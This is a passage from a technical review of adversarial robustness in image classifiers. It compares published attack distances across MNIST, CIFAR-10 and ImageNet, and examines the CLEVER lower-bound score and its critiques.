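|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 100 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 999 | 100% | 1 |

Similarly, the hardest of 100 sampled labels is on average about tenth from last. Sampling therefore overstates the distance to the easiest target and understates the distance to the hardest. The literal reading leads to errors in the same directions. In a footnote, Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target, so 0.32 may be too large. The label that the network ranks last need not be the hardest to reach, just as the runner-up in the toy classifier was not the easiest. On either reading, the true spread on ImageNet is probably wider than 6.9. The ratio of 1.2 for the hardest target is especially fragile, because it would fall to 1 if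 the true ImageNet distance were 17 percent larger.

More labels also widen the spread between the easiest and hardest labels to reach, even when the typical label is no easier or harder. Suppose that an image's targeted distances are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With nine labels, the easiest has an expected distance of 0.70 and the hardest 1.30, a ratio of 1.8. With 999 labels, the expected distances are 0.35 and 1.65, a ratio of 4.7. Real distances are neither independent nor normal, but ImageNet's wider spread could come largely from having more labels.

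Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) provide a partial test in *EAD*. They reran the L2 attack on all three datasets with nine wrong labels as targets. These are all the wrong labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a random nine on ImageNet. They used 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 100 from ImageNet, again with Inception v3.

| Dataset | Easiest of 9 | Random target | Hardest of 9 | Hardest ÷ easiest |
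|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.377 | 1.972 | 2.639 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.209 | 0.392 | 0.546 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.511 | 0.705 | 0.969 | 1.9 |

With equal numbers of targets, the spread is the same on MNIST and ImageNet, and the MNIST distance is 2.7 to 2.8 times the ImageNet distance in all three columns. The change from 4.3 to 1.2 in Carlini and Wagner's results therefore probably comes mostly from how many labels they considered on ImageNet. The drawback of using equal numbers is that the easiest of nine targets gives a poor estimate of ImageNet's minimal adversarial distortion. That target's expected rank is 100, and its average distance of 0.511 is 1.6 times Carlini and Wagner's 0.32.

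A single random target avoids this problem because the expected distance to one randomly drawn label does not automatically change with the number of labels. Weng and colleagues also targeted the runner-up label on ImageNet, which is also defined the same way on every dataset.

Even for random targets, however, the published ImageNet distances differ. The earlier version of Carlini and Wagner's paper gives 0.37, the later version gives 0.96, and Chen and colleagues report 0.705. All three are average L2 distances for Inception v3, found with versions of the same attack. Dividing the MNIST distance from each source by its ImageNet distance makes MNIST 4.1, 1.8 and 2.8 times as robust, respectively. The MNIST network changed between the two versions of Carlini and Wagner's paper, but its average distance only rose from 1.51 to 1.76, so most of the disagreement comes from ImageNet. Different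 images, sampled targets and search settings could all contribute. A ratio of 2 or 3 between datasets is therefore within the range that separate runs on one network can produce.

### Each norm gives a different order

The order of the three datasets also depends on the norm. For every kind of target, the order from largest to smallest distance is MNIST, ImageNet, CIFAR-10 in L2; MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet in L∞; and ImageNet, MNIST, CIFAR-10 in L0.

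The size of the gap also depends on the target and the norm. In L∞, the MNIST distance is 33 times the ImageNet distance for the easiest target, 27 times for a random one and 23 times for the hardest. In L0, the attack changes 5.6, 26 and 158 times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST for the same three targets. The MNIST network therefore looks much more robust in L∞ and the ImageNet network much more robust in L0, while the two look nearly equal in L2 with the hardest target.

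In the earlier version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner wrote that attacks on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers needed 10 to 100 times less distortion than attacks on digits. The L∞ results in that version fit this claim, with ratios of 11 and 28. In L2 the ratios were only 4.9 and 4.1, and in L0 the ImageNet attack changed about four times as many pixels as the MNIST attack.

The L∞ distances for ImageNet may be limited by the smallest step in an ordinary image file, 1/255 (0.0039). In the untargeted column, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the fast gradient method and an iterative version of that method all average 0.004. Attacks of such different strength would probably not agree this closely unless one step was enough for almost every image. If pixels could take any value, the ImageNet distance could well be smaller, and the MNIST distance would then be more than 33 times as large.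 Carlini and Wagner also state that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. That cannot be true for every image and target, because their average distances are 0.006 for random labels and 0.01 for least likely labels, or about 1.5 and 2.6 steps.

An attack that minimises the distance in one norm also can't be relied on to measure the smallest distance in another. Chen and colleagues ran the L2 attack on ImageNet with random targets, and the changes it made had an average L2 size of 0.705 and an average L∞ size of 0.03. The iterative gradient method, built for L∞, reduced the L∞ size to 0.01 but almost tripled the L2 size to 2.079. Their own attack, EAD, adds a penalty on the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Compared with the L2 attack, it lowered the L1 size from 232 to 41 but raised the L2 size to 1.598 and the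 L∞ size to 0.293. ImageNet has the largest distances of the three datasets in L1, as it does in L0. EAD's average L1 distances were 14.1 on MNIST, 6.1 on CIFAR-10 and 40.9 on ImageNet.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) reports that networks also behave differently under L0 and L∞ attacks, and argues that testing in L∞ alone is not enough. Both norms are valid, but a classifier may resist an attacker who can repaint a few pixels (L0) better than one who can add faint noise everywhere (L∞), or the reverse.

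### Dividing by the number of values

Carlini and Wagner warn that "the results between models are not directly comparable" and give image size as an example. They note that an L0 attack changes ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on MNIST, but that an ImageNet image has 114 times as many pixels, so the fraction changed is much smaller. This is true for the easiest target (0.05 percent on ImageNet and 1.1 percent on MNIST) and for a random target (0.5 and 2.0 percent). But for the hardest target, the attack changes a larger fraction on ImageNet (5,200 pixels, or 5.8 percent) than on MNIST (33 pixels, or 4.2 percent), so the comparison still depends on the target after correcting for image size.

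The matching correction in L2 is to divide by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. The table shows Carlini and Wagner's L2 distances with this correction.

| Dataset | √d | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 0.0031 | 0.0060 | 0.0092 |
| ImageNet | 518 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0043 |

Measuring distortion per pixel swaps CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which makes the order the same as in L∞. MNIST's distortion is then 79 times ImageNet's for the easiest target and 22 times for the hardest. Mismatched targets no longer reverse the order either, since MNIST's distortion for the easiest target (0.049) is 11 times ImageNet's for the hardest (0.0043). Chen and colleagues use distortion per pixel when they call ImageNet the easiest dataset to attack and MNIST the hardest.

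Dividing by √d gives equally robust classifiers the same score only if their L2 distances grow in proportion to √d. This holds in one simple case. Suppose an image is enlarged by replacing every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies, and the classifier averages each block and then works as it did on the original image. The smallest L2 change that shifts a block's average by a given amount changes all four copies equally, and it is twice as large as the same shift in the original pixel. Since √d also doubles, the score stays the same.

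Suppose instead that a black border enlarges an MNIST image from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and that the classifier ignores the border. The smallest distortion that changes the label stays the same, 1.36 on average. But √d doubles, so the score falls from 0.049 to 0.024 although the classifier is no easier to fool. Photographs lie between these cases because their extra pixels partly repeat neighbouring pixels and partly add detail.

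A root mean square also doesn't show how unevenly the L2 attack spreads its change over the image. If n values change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the L1 size divided by the L2 size equals √n, so the square of this ratio gives a rough count of the values that account for most of the change. For Chen and colleagues' averages for the easiest targets, this count is about 100 of 784 values on MNIST, 1,200 of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 95,000 of 268,203 on ImageNet. That is 13 percent of the values on MNIST and more than a third on the other two. A person would see a few clearly altered strokes on the digit and no change in the photograph, a difference that the root mean square does not capture.

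### A different attack or a retrained network

The attack's strength also affects the L2 comparison. Carlini and Wagner ran DeepFool on the same networks and obtained L2 distances of 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. Their own attack's untargeted or best-case distances were smaller by factors of 1.6, 5.0 and 2.8. The MNIST distance is 2.5 times the CIFAR-10 distance with DeepFool and 8 times with their attack. In the earlier version of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method gave almost equal averages for random targets, 3.24 on MNIST and 3.13 on CIFAR-10. The new attack gave 1.51 and 0.31. The older method also failed on 17 percent of the CIFAR-10 attempts, which its average leaves out.

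Retraining the network on the same dataset can also change the comparison. Defensive distillation trains a second network of the same design on the first network's probabilities instead of the correct labels. For the distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner report best-case L2 distances of 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance is about double the undistilled network's 0.17 and exceeds ImageNet's 0.32, so the order of these two datasets depends on which CIFAR-10 network is used. Carlini and Wagner still consider the defence a failure, because their attacks succeeded on every image and the distances remained small.

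All of these distances are upper bounds on the smallest adversarial distortion. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) still called Carlini and Wagner's attack the most effective L2 attack for someone with full access to the network, but their own attack, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, reached comparable distances in as few as 100 iterations. The attacks in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) outperformed the best earlier ones on nearly every MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet model tested. In the SuperDeepFool tests, Carlini and Wagner's median distance was 1.3 times SuperDeepFool's on a CIFAR-10 network and 2.3 times on an ImageNet network. If Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimates distances by similar factors on Inception v3, ImageNet's true L2 distances are well below those in the tables. MNIST's lead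 would then be larger, and ImageNet's lead over CIFAR-10 could disappear.

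## The CLEVER score: estimating the smallest distortion by sampling gradients

The distances in the last two sections came from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. In 2018 Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that estimates a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distortion without running an attack. They computed CLEVER scores and attack distances for the same images, using networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

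### A lower bound from the steepest slope

Let c be the classifier's label for the image x, and let j be one rival label. The margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is the lead of c over j, and the label cannot change to j while the margin is positive. Suppose that within a distance R of x, the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance. This steepest rate L is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. For any change δ no larger than R,

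g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x)/L. L bounds the slope only within distance R of x, so the lower bound for label j is the smaller of g(x)/L and R. The untargeted bound is the smallest of these values over the K − 1 rival labels.

L is also the largest norm of the margin's gradient in the ball of radius R around x. For L2 distances this norm is the gradient's Euclidean length, and for L∞ distances it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so g(x)/L becomes the exact formula from the first section. In a deep network the gradient varies, and the bound uses its largest norm in the ball even if the shortest path to the boundary doesn't pass through the point where that norm occurs.

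The margin 0.4 − u − 5v², for which DeepFool gave a wrong estimate, shows the effect. Its slope is √(1 + 100v²), which reaches √(1 + 100R²) at the edge of the ball. The true minimal distortion is 0.26.

| Radius R | Steepest slope L | 0.4 / L | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 5.10 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The bound can't exceed the ball's radius, so a small ball keeps it low, but a large ball can include steep slopes at points that are irrelevant to the smallest distortion. All three bounds are correct, but they vary by more than a factor of two depending on the radius.

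### Estimating the slope from a sample

No search can cover every point of a ball in 784 dimensions, let alone 150,528. The largest gradient norm in a random sample is easy to compute, but it is usually below the true maximum by an unknown amount. CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For one image and one target label, it works as follows.

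1. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point, and take its norm.
3. Keep only the largest norm in the batch.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and use its upper end-point a as the estimate of L.
6. Return g(x)/a, or 5 if that is smaller.

The choice of distribution rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end, as the gradient norms must. Under it, the probability that a batch's maximum is below y is

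exp(−((a − y)/b)^s) for y below a, and 1 for y above a,

where b sets the spread and s the shape. If the fitted end-point is 10 and the margin is 2, for example, the score is 0.20.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the sampled maxima depart from the fitted curve. For every network, the maxima showed no significant departure in at least 93 percent of cases, and usually in more than 99 percent. But a good fit to the sample does not show that the curve's end-point is the steepest slope in the ball. As their appendix explains, the gradient norm in a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes a finite number of values, one for each region of the ball, and the chance of drawing a value is proportional to the volume of its region. The steepest region can be so small that no sampled point lands in it. The estimate of L is then too low and the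 score too high, so the score may not be a valid lower bound.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later added a second bound that uses curvature. The L2 bound is (−b + √(b² + 2h·g(x)))/h, where b is now the gradient norm at the image itself and h is the largest curvature in the ball. In the example above, b is 1 and h is 10 everywhere, so the bound is 0.20 for any radius of 0.2 or more. Curvature also has to be estimated by sampling, and the formula needs a network without ReLUs. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units, the second bound was higher than the first for 82 percent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 percent when the target was random.

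### The same ball in 784 and 150,528 dimensions

Weng and colleagues used the same radius and number of points on all three datasets, but these settings are not equivalent across them. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. If the points are uniform in an L2 ball of radius 5 around an MNIST digit, about 79 percent of them lie between 4.99 and 5 from the digit. Only about 1 in 10³¹² lies within 2.0, a typical attack distance on MNIST. So the sample contains no slopes from the region between the image and its nearest adversarial example, on MNIST or on the larger images.

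The table shows what a distance of 5 amounts to on each dataset. The fourth row gives the farthest that any of the 512,000 points is likely to move along one fixed direction, such as the direction of the nearest adversarial example. A random point's movement along a fixed direction is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5/√d, and the largest of 512,000 such draws is typically about 4.7 standard deviations.

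| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image (d) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Sampled points per value | 653 | 167 | 3.4 |
| Typical change per value, in brightness levels out of 255 | 46 | 23 | 3.3 |
| Farthest movement along one fixed direction | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Attack distance for a random target | 2.0 | 0.37 | about 0.6 |

The sampled points on MNIST are digits under heavy noise, while those on ImageNet are photographs with barely visible noise. None of the ImageNet points is more than about a tenth of the way to the adversarial example, so if the slope rises along that route, the ImageNet sample is the least likely to show it.

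The radius of the sampling ball also affects the score. It is 2.5 times the attack distance on MNIST, about 8 times on ImageNet and 13 times on CIFAR-10. A ball that is too large lowers a correct bound, as in the example, while missing the steepest slopes raises the estimate. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel equally on all three datasets.

### Scores on the three datasets

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer, a convolutional network (CNN) with Carlini and Wagner's design, and two versions of the CNN with defences. On ImageNet they used the pre-trained networks Inception v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. They took 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and skipped images that the network misclassified. Each image had three target labels: the runner-up, a random one and the least likely. The attack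 distances in the table come from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

| Network | Runner-up: attack | Runner-up: CLEVER | Random: attack | Random: CLEVER | Least likely: attack | Least likely: CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CNN | 1.504 | 0.987 | 2.005 | 1.227 | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| CIFAR-CNN | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| Inception v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.628 | 0.524 |
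| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.767 | 0.357 |
| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.837 | 0.617 |

The MNIST network has the largest distances by either measure. Its CLEVER scores are 4 to 7 times those of the ImageNet networks for the runner-up target and 2 to 4 times for the other two targets. The attack gives similar ratios, 5 to 8 for the runner-up and 3 to 4 for the others.

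For the least likely target, the CIFAR-10 network looks more robust than Inception v3 on ImageNet by attack distance (0.836 against 0.628), but less than a third as robust by CLEVER (0.156 against 0.524). The attack distance is the more doubtful measure here. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged only 0.51 on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, even for the hardest of the nine targets. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network, the L2 attack averaged 2.065 for the least likely target, while the iterative gradient method averaged 1.540 in L2, although it is built for L∞. An L2 attack that had finished its search should not produce larger L2 changes than that method. Weng and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between score and attack distance as a sign that a better attack exists, and this seems to be such a case.

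CLEVER is less convincing for small differences in robustness. With random targets, the attack ranks the ImageNet networks, from most to least robust, as ResNet-50, MobileNet and Inception v3, while CLEVER ranks them in the opposite order. The attack distances differ by less than 10 percent, so their order could easily change with other images. But the CLEVER scores differ by more than 50 percent, and the attack distances show no gap that large.

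In L∞, the scores are much farther below the attack distances. For random targets, the iterative gradient method averaged 0.264 on MNIST-CNN and 0.012 on Inception v3, while CLEVER gave 0.088 and 0.002. The MNIST-CNN value is 22 times the Inception v3 value by the attack and about 44 times by CLEVER. Both ratios are imprecise, because CLEVER's ImageNet scores have only one significant digit and the attack's limit on the change came from a list whose smallest entry was 0.01, more than the 0.006 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on average.

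Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, on 100 images each. An untargeted score needs K − 1 runs per image, which is 9 on these datasets and 999 on ImageNet. One batch of 1,024 gradients took 8.9 seconds for Inception v3 on a single graphics card, so a run of 500 batches would take 74 minutes, and the 999 runs for one ImageNet image would take 51 days. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches per run usually gave similar scores, but even with 50, one image would take five days.

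In the notes to the released *CLEVER* code, huanzhang12 recommends the runner-up target as a rough substitute. The notes include a photograph of a bustard that ResNet-50 labels correctly, with CLEVER scores of 0.13 for the runner-up label (ptarmigan), 0.61 for a random label (pay-phone) and 0.64 for the least likely label (chickadee). The corresponding attack distances are 0.16, 0.82 and 0.85. The runner-up is clearly the easiest target of the three, but the other 996 labels remain untested.

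On the small datasets, the runner-up score is only a rough substitute for the untargeted score. MNIST-CNN's average score was 0.987 for the runner-up and 0.721 untargeted, and CIFAR-CNN's was 0.123 and 0.072. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the runner-up score was 2.7 times the untargeted one. Part of the difference may be due to the untargeted scores using fewer images. But if the runner-up score can be this far off with nine rival classes, it could considerably overstate the untargeted score on ImageNet, which has many more.

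### Scores above the attack distance

An image's true lower bound can't exceed its attack distance, so the average lower bound over a set of images can't exceed their average attack distance. But 5 of CLEVER's 33 L2 averages are above the average attack distance, which is too high for a lower bound. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the L2 score for the runner-up target averaged 1.383, while the attack distance averaged 1.128. On the matching CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.599 and 0.262. The MNIST network with bounded ReLU, a defence that caps each unit's output, had average scores above the attack distance for all three targets, including 3.312 against 2.349 for the least likely label.

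The scores of the two networks with one hidden layer also barely change with the target label. On MNIST they are 1.383, 1.432 and 1.409 for the runner-up, random and least likely labels, while the attack distances rise from 1.128 to 1.833 and 2.575. Margins are smallest for the runner-up by definition, so the estimated slopes must also be smaller for it, by almost the same proportion, which the attack distances don't support.

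For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues also counted the individual images whose L2 score exceeded the attack distance.

| Network | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Inception v3 | 15% | 23% | 25% |

Weng and colleagues add that the excess was fairly small on Inception v3. But these percentages count only scores above the attack distance. A score below that distance can still exceed the true minimum, so the real failure rate may be higher. Inception v3 also has the highest scores relative to its attack distances, about 80 percent on average. That could mean the attack was nearly optimal, as Weng and colleagues conclude from the small gaps on most images, or that the scores were too high.

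### Two sets of distances for Inception v3

Both Weng and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner ran the same L2 attack on Inception v3, and their averages differ widely.

| Target | Carlini and Wagner | Weng and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted / runner-up | 0.32 | 0.287 | 1.1 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.595 | 1.6 |
| Least likely | 2.22 | 0.628 | 3.5 |

The difference affects the comparison with MNIST. For the hardest target, the MNIST network is 1.2 times as robust as Inception v3 by Carlini and Wagner's figures, but 3.8 times as robust by those of Weng and colleagues for the least likely label.

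Part of the difference in the last row may come from definitions, since Carlini and Wagner's 2.22 may be for the hardest of 100 random labels instead of the label ranked last. In the results of Weng and colleagues, the label ranked last is only 1.1 to 1.4 times as far away as a random label. Carlini and Wagner's 2.22 is 2.3 times their distance for a random label, which fits the hardest of 100 labels better. This does not explain the difference for random targets, which both papers define in the same way.

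Preprocessing could change the scale of the distances. According to OpenVINO's *Converting TensorFlow Slim Image Classification Model Library Models*, the standard preprocessing for Inception networks maps pixel values to a range from −1 to 1, which doubles distances relative to the 0-to-1 scale. If only Carlini and Wagner had measured this way, converting their 0.96 to the 0-to-1 scale would give 0.48, which overcorrects because it is below 0.595. They also state that they use the 0-to-1 scale. Test code by Carlini (2016) adds 0.5 to the pixel values of digits before displaying them, which suggests a range from −0.5 to 0.5, but distances are the same in that range because it has the same width.

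Image size is another possible explanation. Weng and colleagues give 150,528 values for an ImageNet image, which corresponds to 224 × 224 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner used 299 × 299. The smaller size may just be a typical value for the dataset. Even if Weng and colleagues ran Inception v3 on smaller images, and L2 distances grow with √d, the 0.96 would only fall to 0.72.

The number of iterations does not explain why Carlini and Wagner found larger distances than Weng and colleagues. Weng and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations on ImageNet, while Carlini and Wagner describe 10,000 for each of 20 values of the constant c, at least when comparing their penalties. Rony and colleagues note that the attack often needs thousands of iterations, so the longer search should have found the smaller distances. Weng and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each network, which may have helped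 them find smaller distances.

Rounding could explain more. Carlini and Wagner's distances include rounding to whole brightness levels, while Weng and colleagues describe no such step. A distance of 0.595 spread over 268,203 values is a typical change of 0.29 levels per value, and rounding removes any change below half a level. If the network is linear near the image and its weight differences are normally distributed, achieving the same effect with whole levels raises the distance from 0.595 to about 0.80, more than half of the way to 0.96. But the same calculation raises the runner-up distance from 0.287 to about 0.51, well above Carlini and Wagner's untargeted 0.32. This doesn't rule out rounding, because an untargeted attack may find a nearer label than the runner-up, but rounding fits the untargeted distance poorly.

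The images also differed, with Carlini and Wagner using 1,000 and Weng and colleagues 100. The network's weights may have differed too, since Inception v3 can exist in several trained versions. Weng and colleagues later tested DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, and got 0.528 for random targets, close to their results for the other three networks. This suggests that the lower distances come from their set-up rather than from Inception v3 itself, but the published details do not establish a cause.

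### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not guaranteed to be a bound. His counterexample puts a staircase function, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, in front of an ordinary network, which rounds every pixel value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels. With c = 255, the network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant, which would raise the score to its cap of 5.

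The theorem behind CLEVER does not cover functions with jumps, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp so that the theorem applies. Its bound is then correct but very small because the ramps are steep. The narrower the ramps, the less likely any finite sample is to hit one. The flaw is therefore in the sampling, and checking whether the score changes with more batches would not reveal it.

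Goodfellow also objected that computers round all numbers, so any non-constant function on a computer changes in jumps. Some units can also saturate, which makes their output so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. These are forms of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. A user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell from it whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

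In the notes to the code, huanzhang12 rejects these comments as "inappropriate and not applicable". CLEVER is meant for network designers with full access to the network, and automatic differentiation software computes gradients from the network's formulas, not from differences between rounded outputs. This answers the claim that every function on a computer is effectively a staircase for CLEVER, but it does not help with a real staircase layer, whose exact derivative is zero.

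*On Extensions of CLEVER* addresses that case with backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The image still passes through the staircase, but the gradient calculation treats the staircase as if it returned its input unchanged. Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121 with 100 ImageNet images and two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression.

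| Target | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 19 to 28 percent instead of jumping to the cap, so the transformations no longer made the network look more robust. Weng and colleagues also argue that saturation is not a problem, because CLEVER uses the logits instead of the probabilities. But Goodfellow's example involved saturated units inside the network.

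The repaired score is also no longer a bound for the network people actually use. With 3-bit colour, brightness levels 32 to 63 all become 32, and level 31 becomes 0. Darkening a pixel from 32 to 31 therefore changes the network's input by 32 levels, but the approximation counts this as a change of one level. The repair also works only if the user knows which layer masks the gradients and has a substitute for it. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates under those conditions. Unknown masking remained difficult to find. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that researchers who suspected masking still had to design an attack strong enough to find the adversarial examples that standard attacks missed.

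## Experiments that change only the number of classes

The distances in the previous sections do not show how much of the difference between datasets is due to the number of classes, K, because the images and the networks' design and training also differed. Some researchers have tried to vary only K, and others have proved limits that depend on K. Part of the effect follows from the definition of the untargeted distance alone.

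### The nearest of many rivals

The effect of K on the smallest of the K − 1 targeted distances depends on which labels are added or removed. In the toy classifier from the first section, an image labelled A lies 0.20 from label B and 0.40 from label C. Merging B and C into one label reduces K from 3 to 2 and leaves the smallest distance at 0.20. Merging A and B also gives K = 2 but doubles the distance to 0.40, because a move from A to B no longer counts as an error.

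To estimate the average effect, take the independent normal distances from the discussion of Carlini and Wagner's attacks again, now with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.4. Let F(t) be the probability that one given rival lies within distance t. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − F(t))^(K − 1).

At t = 1.2, F(t) is 2.3 percent, so with nine rivals, 81 percent of images have no rival within that distance. With 999 rivals, about one image in ten billion has none. The expected distance to the nearest rival is 1.41 with nine rivals and 0.70 with 999, while the expected distance to a random target is 2.0 in both cases. The thousand-class network would therefore look half as robust as the ten-class network by the untargeted score and equally robust by the random-target score.

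The size of this effect depends on how much the distances vary. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the two minima would be 1.85 and 1.68, only 9 percent apart.

Real distances are not independent either. In the formula for a linear classifier, the distance to every rival depends on the same score f_c(x) and the same weights w_c. An image with a high score for its own label therefore tends to be far from all its rivals at once. If every pair of distances has correlation ρ, the expected minimum becomes

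2.0 − 0.4 · √(1 − ρ) · m,

where m is the expected maximum of K − 1 independent standard normal draws (1.49 for nine and 3.24 for 999). The table gives the result for three correlations.

| Class count K | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
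| 100 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.59 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.9, going from 10 to 1,000 classes lowers the expected minimum by 12 percent instead of half.

Similar labels also weaken the effect. If the 999 rivals formed 99 groups of near copies, with one distance per group, the expected minimum would be 1.00, the same as for 100 classes. But similarity can also bring the nearest rival closer. For a photograph of one breed of dog, a similar breed may be much nearer than we would expect if all the distances came from the same distribution. Adding that one label could lower the minimum distance more than adding hundreds of unrelated ones.

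The closest thing to a test on a fixed network is a comparison on Inception v3 between the easiest of nine random targets and an untargeted attack. The average distortions differed by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.0 in the independent example, but the two averages come from different images and search settings.

Even unrelated labels can matter when there are many of them. The last layer of a network usually compares the image's features, a list of numbers from the earlier layers, with one weight vector per class. A smaller angle between the two gives the class a higher score. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) measured these angles for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They averaged 66.8° for the image's own class and 90.0° (standard deviation 3.0°) for the other classes.

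If these angles were independent normal draws, the smallest would average 85.5° among nine wrong classes and 80.2° among 999. If the weight vectors also had equal length, the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class would be 29 percent smaller with 999 wrong classes than with nine. This estimate is rough because Wang pooled the angles over many images, and a smaller lead does not necessarily mean a smaller distance.

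### Merging classes on CIFAR-10

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) varied the number of classes without changing the training images. They chose one CIFAR-10 class as class 1 and trained nine versions of ResNet-18. The version with j labels kept classes 1 to j − 1 separate and merged all the others into one superclass. With two labels, the task was class 1 against everything else, and with ten it was the ordinary CIFAR-10 task. They repeated the experiment 20 times with the classes in random order, because some classes are easier to attack than others.

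All nine versions used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever the change exceeds an L2 norm of 0.5.

All nine versions were tested on the same two-way task, telling class 1 from everything else. An attack on a class-1 image succeeded if the network no longer labeled it class 1, and an attack on any other image succeeded only if the network then labeled it class 1. If class 1 was "dog", turning a cat into an airplane did not count. For the ten-label network, this scoring has the same effect as merging the other nine labels after training. The extra labels therefore could not lower the distance simply by adding more possible errors. Any difference between the versions had to come from retraining, which could move the boundary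 around class 1.

Qian and colleagues mainly measured robust accuracy at several values of ε, and found that it fell as the number of labels rose. Reducing the labels from ten to six helped little, but reducing them to four or two made the network significantly more robust. They also plotted the distances from the test images to the decision boundary, and found that the ten-label network could be fooled by smaller changes than the two-label one.

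The independent example shows a similar pattern. Its expected distance rises only from 1.41 to 1.53 as the number of classes falls from ten to six, but from 1.66 to 2.00 as it falls from four to two. However, the scoring rule excludes that explanation here. A more likely cause is that the two-label network trains against exactly the attacks that count in the test, while the ten-label network must also learn to resist changes from cat to airplane, which the test ignores. By contrast, when the networks were trained on unaltered images, ordinary accuracy on the two-way task rose slightly with the number of labels. The finer labels therefore carried useful information, but that information did not make the networks more robust.

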